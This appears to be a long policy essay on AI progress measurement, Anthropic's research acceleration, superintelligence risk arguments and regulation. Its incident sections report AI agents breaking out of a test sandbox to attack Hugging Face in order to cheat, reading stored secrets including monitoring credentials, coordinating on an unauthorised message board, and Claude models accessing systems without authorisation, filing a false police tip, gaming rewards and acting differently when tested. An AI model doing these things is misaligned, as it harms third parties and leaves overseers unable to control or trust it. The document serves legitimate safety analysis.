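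METR's measure has since run short of difficult tasks. METR can measure an agent's ability accurately only if the agent solves some tasks and fails others, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest. Understanding AI, a newsletter, concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. It also pointed out that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of people's work. Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to design each one and human experts must spend days or weeks completing it.

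In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member guessed that agents would have time horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, but doubted that METR could build the tasks needed to confirm it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Tests that cannot measure the best models are poor evidence of a slowdown, and they also cannot show the size of an acceleration.

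### Why Epoch saw no speed-up until November

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the trend by fitting a line to the scores of models that set a record when they came out. Those scores rose by 6 points a year before September 2024 and have risen by 14 points a year since. The change coincided with the release of OpenAI's o1 models, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

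In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether that acceleration was real and found it in three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggested that companies had not trained their models for such conditions. The index also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, which made a change harder to detect.

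When Epoch updated the index with data from 1 September 2026, it found no second acceleration. A straight line fitted the scores of the thirteen record-setting models since o1-mini well. The most recent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5 in June. None of the models Epoch listed from July and the first half of August beat it, while the trend line rose to about 165 by the end of August. Judged by released models alone, the frontier was slightly below the trend.

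Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch scored it at 174 in its newsletter two days later. The September line had predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174. The model was about six points above the line, or five months ahead of it at 14 points a year. Within about a week, Epoch placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at roughly the same level.

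A score at the top of the interval does not establish a new trend. Similar results from two companies make it less likely that the score was a one-off, though Epoch derived both scores from overlapping sets of benchmarks. The scale also has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether a six-point gain is the same improvement in ability at 170 as at 130.

### The acceleration inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of an acceleration comes from models that the public could not use. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

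METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which also covers unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

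Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

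METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

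Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing the full report might not settle the matter. The assessment is much better evidence than a company's own announcement, but it covers only one company, and METR has published only part of its reasoning.

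In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

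The unreleased models also explain much of the disagreement with Epoch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise steady progress. He thinks the unreleased models' scores rule this out. If he is right, the public evidence is months behind what the companies know.

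### From faster research to a feedback loop

Doubling overall progress may require much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the required increase in three steps. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each had contributed one unit of progress a year. To double the total while training runs grow only as fast as before, better algorithms would have to contribute three units. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the credit.

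Researchers also need computers to test new algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power:

progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the rate at which algorithms improve takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

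The easiest discoveries come first, so each later improvement takes more work. After several months of faster progress, researchers need extra help to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's employees informally report about twelve times, but this only weakly supports Cotra's estimate, because people who use AI often count extra tasks they would not have bothered to do before.

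The square-root formula matters a great deal here because under it, extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, used stricter assumptions to examine Anthropic's earlier report of an eightfold increase in code, and warned against reading it as an eightfold increase in research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can speed up the other half, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model. If work other than coding were such a strict bottleneck, however, AI could hardly have doubled Anthropic's overall progress by writing code alone, so either AI now helps with other parts of research or METR has overestimated its effect.

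How fast AI advances depends on whether the gains from using it in research compound, and one year of data fits either possibility. If each model helps researchers build a better one sooner, and that one helps even more, Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Progress could instead settle at twice the old rate if good ideas get harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

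The acceleration also challenges the joint article's prediction that, before strong AGI, partial automation would speed up AI research "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated" progress as a doubling due to AI, and Cotra thinks the company has reached that threshold. Mowshowitz considers the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though the estimates behind that scenario had been moved later.

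### The forecasting record

Forecasters have often underestimated AI's capabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. The superforecasters who took part, people with exceptional records of prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

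A single miss proves little, since an event with a 2.3% chance will occasionally happen. But people who work on AI full time have made similar errors since. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research had earlier forecast that AI might roughly double the pace of research engineering inside the leading companies by early 2027. If Cotra's arithmetic is roughly right, Anthropic passed that level before the end of 2026.

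Some forecasts overestimated AI's effects on society. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's data about automated research, Narayanan recalls that a year earlier, people expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all code. Many companies have since more or less reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster, still need engineers, and have not clearly improved their products for users. Many people who correctly predicted superhuman scores on programming tests were wrong about what those scores would mean for programmers.

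### The remaining case for slower progress

Computing power could limit how fast AI advances. Becker thinks the straight lines on METR's growth charts are a good default forecast because they have lasted through large changes in scale, but that they could flatten if companies expanded computing power and other inputs more slowly. They could also steepen after an advance as important as the transformer. METR's assessment shows that Anthropic sped up without unusually fast growth in computing power, but it can't show how long that will last, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

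Narayanan argues that automating tasks does not necessarily speed up science. Individual scientists have become more productive for decades while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed. AI could make this worse, because researchers who rely on similar models may pursue similar ideas. Companies can count experiments and lines of code immediately but can recognise an important discovery only in retrospect, so they may optimise for those counts instead. METR's finding partly answers this concern, because METR measured what the models could do rather than how much code employees wrote. But benchmark scores are also easy to count, and an AI research team could become very good at raising them without making important discoveries.

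AI's skills are also uneven. In experiments by Narayanan's group, agents doing open-ended research lacked creativity and judgement. He gives this little weight because better models may soon overcome it, and bases his argument instead on how work is organised. People can give AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but they keep the work between tasks, such as deciding what to do next and whether a result makes sense. He therefore expects humans to remain a bottleneck even if AI can complete every specified task. At the time of his note, Anthropic's chart still showed 0% for the highest level of automation.

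AI takes over this intermediate work in the second step of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project need only show that a few AI companies will let AI choose and interpret experiments, not that hospitals or law firms will adopt it quickly. Other sceptics dispute the loop itself. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argued against it in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September, six weeks before METR's assessment.

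Narayanan accepts that a closed loop would be different. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, he said his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern (Narayanan, 2026). Even then, he did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In his later note, he argued that a fully closed loop could upset the balance of control between people and AI, and that regulators should target it rather than computing power or superintelligence. He and *AI 2027* thus agree on which development would be most dangerous but disagree about how close it is.

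### Adoption in 2026

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Revenue shows only that customers find AI worth buying. A firm can pay for AI and still take years to reorganise its work around it, as the software industry is doing.

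Security research has changed much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partner organisations were already using it for this. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch thinks AI is finding vulnerabilities in large numbers, though the timing does not prove that it found most of these.

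Kapoor and Narayanan's model allows for this kind of speed in tasks where mistakes do little harm. A false alarm takes up some of a security team's time, and a few expert organisations can search widely used programs for flaws without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. Repairs take longer because, after a developer fixes a flaw, every hospital, school and company that runs the software still has to install the new version.

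Cotra told Narayanan in 2025 that AI will not have changed every job until the most cautious profession adopts it, but the first serious harm may come from whoever adopts it fastest. The slow spread of AI in offices is therefore poor evidence about when AI could first do great damage.

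## Whether mistakes could be noticed and corrected in time

People usually make a technology safe by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Flying became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed the next aircraft. But if a single mistake with AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people, nobody could correct it afterwards, so safeguards would have to prevent it. Much of the case for acting early depends on such a mistake being possible.

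Irreversibility also makes waiting too long to prevent a disaster look much worse than pausing AI unnecessarily, because a government can lift a pause but could not undo the disaster. Delay can do permanent harm too, since people may die during an unnecessary pause from diseases that AI later helps to cure. Economists have formal models for weighing the two errors, but those models need an estimate of how likely a permanent disaster is and whether anyone would see it coming.

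### One attempt at superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once AI is powerful enough, nobody gets a second attempt at aligning it. They divide the future into two periods. In the earlier one, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. In the later one, a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only in the earlier period, but the ideas must work in the later one "on the first try", a phrase Adler quotes from them in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

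On this view, success with weaker systems is poor evidence, because a weak system may behave well only as long as misbehaving would gain it nothing. A much stronger system has options that no earlier system had. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to older kinds of engineering. Engineers cannot reach a space probe to repair it after launch. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. Attackers search computer systems for rare flaws that ordinary use would never expose. They think superintelligence would combine all these difficulties, and that its builders would understand it far less than engineers understand reactors.

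Their conclusion needs four premises:

1. Companies will build a system that could defeat humanity if it tried.
2. Anything like current methods will fail to give that system goals compatible with human survival.
3. Tests on weaker systems will not expose the problem in a form that engineers can fix.
4. Once the system acts, neither people nor other AI systems will be able to stop it and recover.

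Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about a 41% chance that all of them are true. That is far from the certainty in the book's title, but few people would accept that level of risk from any other technology. The sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* similarly thinks the thesis is probably true under current conditions, but is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares.

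A review in Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question is the most relevant to the one-attempt argument. If developers build many intermediate systems, each slightly stronger than the one before, they get many chances to see a safety method fail, and they can use the earlier systems to help fix it.

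Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the series still ends with a first system capable of winning, and that every lesson from earlier systems has to hold for that one. Small steps reduce the difference between that system and the one before it, but the difference will be large if AI research becomes automated and capabilities jump from one model to the next. The premise about testing therefore depends partly on how fast AI advances.

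### Small harms and resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the argument's starting premise. They regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as an incoherent idea. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of very advanced AI, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work. They also expect dangerous flaws to show up first in small forms, because a firm has little reason to trust a system with important decisions when it has done badly at unimportant ones. After a small failure, the developer can repair the product, a court can award damages and a regulator can write a rule.

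Their policy proposals aim to reduce uncertainty and build resilience. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, for example by paying for research on risks and collecting data on how people use AI and how it fails. Resilience can protect against harm from several sources, while a safeguard inside one model protects only against that model. For example, a hospital with good offline backups can recover its records whether a criminal, a rogue AI or a faulty update destroyed them.

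Many of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan recommend would be useful under almost any forecast. They include:

- mandatory reporting of incidents
- protection for whistleblowers and for researchers who look for flaws
- early-warning systems
- more technical expertise in government
- help for defenders, such as software developers, in adopting AI
- support for institutions that AI may weaken, including a free press

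They also favour competition between developers, open release of models and several regulators instead of one. They accept that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever appeared.

They warn against nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build advanced models, bans on models that anyone can download, and export controls on hardware. They doubt governments could enforce such limits for long. They also think a world dependent on a few closely guarded models would be brittle, since one flaw or theft could affect everyone. In their view, if AI turned out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse by deepening problems such as inequality.

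Resilience has its own timing problem because the defence must exist before the attack. Fist and Khan contrast software with biological viruses. A developer with early access to a powerful model can find and patch software weaknesses before attackers get the same ability. Nobody can patch a human population this way, and protective equipment or safeguards against misuse might not be ready in time for an AI-assisted biological attack. Resilience also helps only people who are still alive and in charge after the shock. It does not answer the fourth premise above, though it is a good response to a wide range of accidents and crimes.

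### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software in what it called a "highly isolated environment". According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models broke out, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test, because they inferred that it might hold related material.

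*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The agents took full control of at least one of Hugging Face's machines and copied four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. The immediate damage was limited, though Booth notes that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

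Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two warnings that OpenAI received, both reported in the company's own technical report. Around late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about the same activity, and the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

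Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, about seven weeks after the first sign inside OpenAI. It did not yet know who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents began the intrusion that gave them administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI publicly identified its models as Hugging Face's attackers on 21 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

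The delay arose partly because OpenAI watched its internal coding agents closely but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. It also had no legal duty to tell anyone. According to Booth, California and New York require large developers to report a critical incident only if it could kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and the attack fell below that threshold.

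Gradualists can cite much of what happened in support of their view. The harm was small, people noticed it, and the investigation found a likely cause. OpenAI discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the intended tools were missing or broken. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published by the rival company Anthropic on 31 August, describes a test of a similar explanation. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own rewards. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models did. Within six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, researchers had an explanation supported by an experiment.

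The incident is harder to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI. Nobody had deployed these agents or decided to trust them with access to Hugging Face. Customers can't prevent the damage a model does while its developer is still testing it, however cautious they are.

Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now told Booth that sandboxes (software environments meant to contain a program) are "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. If Khlaaf is right, established safety engineering could have prevented the escape. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what to expect from far more powerful models if developers cannot contain these. Better containment would probably have stopped the July models, but it is much less certain how long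 it would hold against their successors.

Some people expect defensive AI to supply the missing protection. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, thinks the July incident tested that idea and that it "came up short". It was a poor test, because OpenAI had not set its AI monitors to watch the evaluation system. More troublingly, the agents read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and an AI that can reach its monitors may be able to disable them.

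### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. An outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open, so the models did not need to break out of the test environment. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases, but the search missed a batch. According to SecurityWeek, the company found a fourth case in that batch in August while gathering material for METR. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January.

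Anthropic published more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to federal, state or local government agencies, and had worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said the real-world impact was minimal. It described most of them as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

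In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

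| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When people found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July, with signs from about late May | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI by 21 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (who was responsible) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system | January | Anthropic in August | 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false murder tip | 18 July | Police on 7 October | 9 October |

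A false tip can sit in a spam folder for months without hurting anyone. The January break-in is more worrying, because Anthropic had the transcript all along and found it only when preparing for an outside investigation. The incident with the shortest delay in the table was the one whose victim was able to detect the attack on its own. Less obvious failures may take longer to find, and some may never be found.

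### Whether anyone slowed down

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

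The attack was only one of the reasons OpenAI changed its plans. The company had also found signs that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. This is one of the few times an if-then commitment has visibly affected a developer's plans, although smaller training runs continued throughout and OpenAI was already rewriting the policy.

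The most useful change may be the new procedure for responding to alerts. On 27 June, the staff on call could look at an alert and let the test continue. Under the new rules, they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

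The company restarted the large training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its technical report on the attack. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. It had modelled a test on the July attack to see whether a model would target surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, attempted this in 56% of trials without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

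This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced the failure it knew about, but weaker evidence about a failure that nobody has seen yet. A model that recognised the test could also score zero. Anthropic's cases suggest that whether a model thinks it is in a test affects its behaviour. Its testers had told Claude that the environment was a simulation, and Anthropic suspects that the models explained away signs that they were on the real internet.

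In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. After the July incidents it paused outside security tests of unreleased models and kept higher-risk training environments closed for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations after the October cases.

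Anthropic also argued in August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared the two companies' measures and concluded that "neither is stopping". METR's October assessment found that Anthropic's models were probably improving twice as fast as before, and gave no sign that the corrections had slowed the company much.

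Governments responded mainly with inquiries and proposals. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. In October the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fist and Khan worry that a more frightening event could produce hasty or draconian laws, and cite a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of what politicians might turn to.

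### Why slow change need not be safe

The danger discussed so far is a sudden event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk, where a catastrophe has one overwhelming cause, such as a superintelligence that escapes control. Kasirzadeh contrasts it with accumulative risk, where many smaller harms together weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived causes a collapse.

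In Kasirzadeh's illustration, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption interact for years. For instance, disinformation makes people distrust official warnings, so a later attack on the power grid does more damage. No single harm looks like a threat to civilisation. An agency that handles fraud and another that handles grid security might each do competent work and still miss how the problems reinforce each other.

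The main weakness of this account is that harms also prompt repairs. Banks that lose money to fraud improve their checks, and newspapers that publish fakes learn to verify their material. Kasirzadeh describes how damage could accumulate faster than repair but does not show that it will. Almost any social problem could also be part of such a story. The distinction still matters for policy, because a ban on superintelligence would do little about accumulative risk, while resilience addresses it directly, provided that someone tracks the combined effect of the harms.

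Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slow loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions can prosper without people, and people lose much of their power to object.

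People could gradually lose power without any AI going rogue. A company replaces staff with AI because its competitors have done so. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI firms has less reason to please its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore theirs. Wealthy AI-run businesses lobby for laws that suit them, while people increasingly get their news and companionship from AI. Each decision may benefit whoever makes it. By the time most people want to reverse the trend, they may lack the economic and political means to do so, and the loss would be as permanent as a sudden defeat.

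Critics can object that people would still own the AI systems and vote. Pensioners have considerable political influence although most no longer work. AI that reliably served its users could also warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that ownership and voting rights depend on institutions that may stop needing public support, and that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers. Neither side has much direct evidence, since no state has ever been able to do without most of its people.

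The argument is awkward for both camps. On this account, the slow diffusion that reassures gradualists is part of the danger, because a harm that develops over decades may never produce the incident that prompts a regulator to act. But a pause would only postpone the harm unless governments used the time to protect people's influence, since firms would have the same reasons to replace workers when the pause ended.

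### What a warning must do

Waiting for evidence before responding can work only if the warning comes early enough for the remedy, people understand it and somebody acts on it. The signs inside OpenAI came about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack, which was ample time to stop a test but far too little to pass a law. A slow loss of human influence may leave years to respond, but there will be no obvious warning, so someone would have to choose in advance what to measure, such as how much public revenue still depends on human work, and what level would justify intervention.

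The weakest point in July was people's understanding of the warnings. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but the people who received the alert did not understand it. Anthropic's reviewers had made a similar mistake with training environments, dismissing some correct warnings as false positives. More disclosure would help outsiders see patterns that one company misses, but current reporting thresholds would exclude nearly everything that happened in 2026.

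The companies acted once the damage was public, and faster than any legislature could have, but they also decided for themselves when the danger had passed. That may be tolerable while the failures are stolen code and a false police tip. It is a poor arrangement for the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a weaker model's misbehaviour is the only warning anyone will get. A developer would then have to treat that misbehaviour as a reason to stop the next model, even though patching the current one would be cheaper.

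## Whether to make rules before the evidence is in

A developer can stop a test the same day a model misbehaves. Legislators have to decide much further ahead, usually while researchers still disagree about the danger. They may regulate the wrong thing if they act too early, but if they wait, the technology may have become too widespread or too powerful to change.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the 1920s, for example, refiners could have chosen an additive other than lead for petrol. By the time scientists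 had measured lead's effects on children, refineries and cars depended on it, and the United States took more than twenty years to phase it out.

The law review article *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) likewise argues that when regulators first hear of a technology, the information they need to decide how to regulate it does not yet exist. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to reverse and actively looking for mistakes. Economists had already begun to put a value on keeping such options open.

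AI fits the pattern only partly. A company needs only days to retrain or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which is far easier than rebuilding a refinery, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Collingridge also assumed that late changes would be difficult but possible, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could correct a misaligned superintelligence.

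The dilemma is also worse for some risks than for others, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Societies have coped better when they understood how the harm happens, even if the technology was new. They have also coped better when equipment and official routines had caution built in, and when the risk came from research rather than a product already in use.

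AI-assisted hacking is a fairly good candidate for early rules because security experts know how computer intrusions work. Loss of control over AI is a worse candidate because researchers still argue about its causes. But some of that risk arises during research. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A rule about testing procedures at a handful of companies could have addressed that danger without affecting anyone who uses AI at work.

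### The evidence dilemma and precaution

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from about thirty countries under Yoshua Bengio, called the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". A bill analysis for the California Assembly quotes the report's warning that measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. The dilemma is worse if AI gains new abilities abruptly, because weak evidence may then become overwhelming within weeks.

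Bengio's team mentioned two partial solutions. Developers can promise safeguards that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, or governments can require evidence of safety before a release. If tests are inconclusive, developers can carry on under the first approach but have to wait under the second.

The second arrangement is a form of the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. For example, a regulator who keeps a drug off the market to avoid side effects may harm patients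 the drug would have cured. In the case of AI, a rule against every serious risk would forbid both pausing development and continuing it.

Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. If the worst outcome would be catastrophic and regulators cannot reliably estimate its probability, they may take special measures against it without waiting for an estimate. They must still consider the cost, prefer the least expensive measure that works, and check whether the precaution creates catastrophic risks of its own. On this test, mandatory checks for loss of control are fairly easy to justify. A worldwide pause is harder to justify because its supporters must also show that it would not leave the world in greater danger.

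An opinion piece from the University at Buffalo (2019) defends the usual alternative to early rules, letting courts handle the first injuries and writing a regulation once a pattern appears. Its example is electric scooters, with 1,500 reported injuries in 38.5 million rides, or about one in 26,000. The method works for scooters because the injuries are common enough to study and small enough to compensate. It would also work for many uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, but not for engineered pandemics, since the first one could kill millions of people. Someone can therefore consistently want early rules for the pandemic risk and not for the hiring software.

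### Evidence-based policy and its critics

In their 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani, Li and their co-authors tried to resolve the dilemma by proposing rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to disclose information and report incidents. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led a group that applied the idea in the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The report was published on 17 June 2025 and recommended a "trust, but verify" approach without endorsing any bill, according to a California Senate press release.

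The California group defined evidence broadly, to include observed harms, simulations, deliberate attempts to make models fail, and the history of other industries. It pointed out that people could predict what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. A legislature that accepts only observed harm will always be too late to prevent a disaster that happens once, so the broader definition removes much of the conflict between requiring evidence and acting early.

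SB 53, the California law that followed, drew on the group's recommendations and is the leading example of transparency-first regulation. According to the Senate release on the bill, large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The law also protects employees who reveal a critical risk.

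In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a demand for strong evidence can itself be biased, because the existing evidence is a skewed sample. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study familiar and measurable harms more than new or diffuse ones, and much of the field depends on industry money. A lack of evidence for a risk may only mean that few people have looked. They compare the present debate with those over tobacco and fossil fuels, as the *Science* article does.

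The tobacco comparison is imperfect. By the mid-1960s, doctors had extensive data linking smoking to cancer, which tobacco companies disputed, but nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. The comparison fits better when AI companies hold evidence that outsiders cannot see. In November 2026, for instance, METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic's rate of progress but not most of the evidence behind them.

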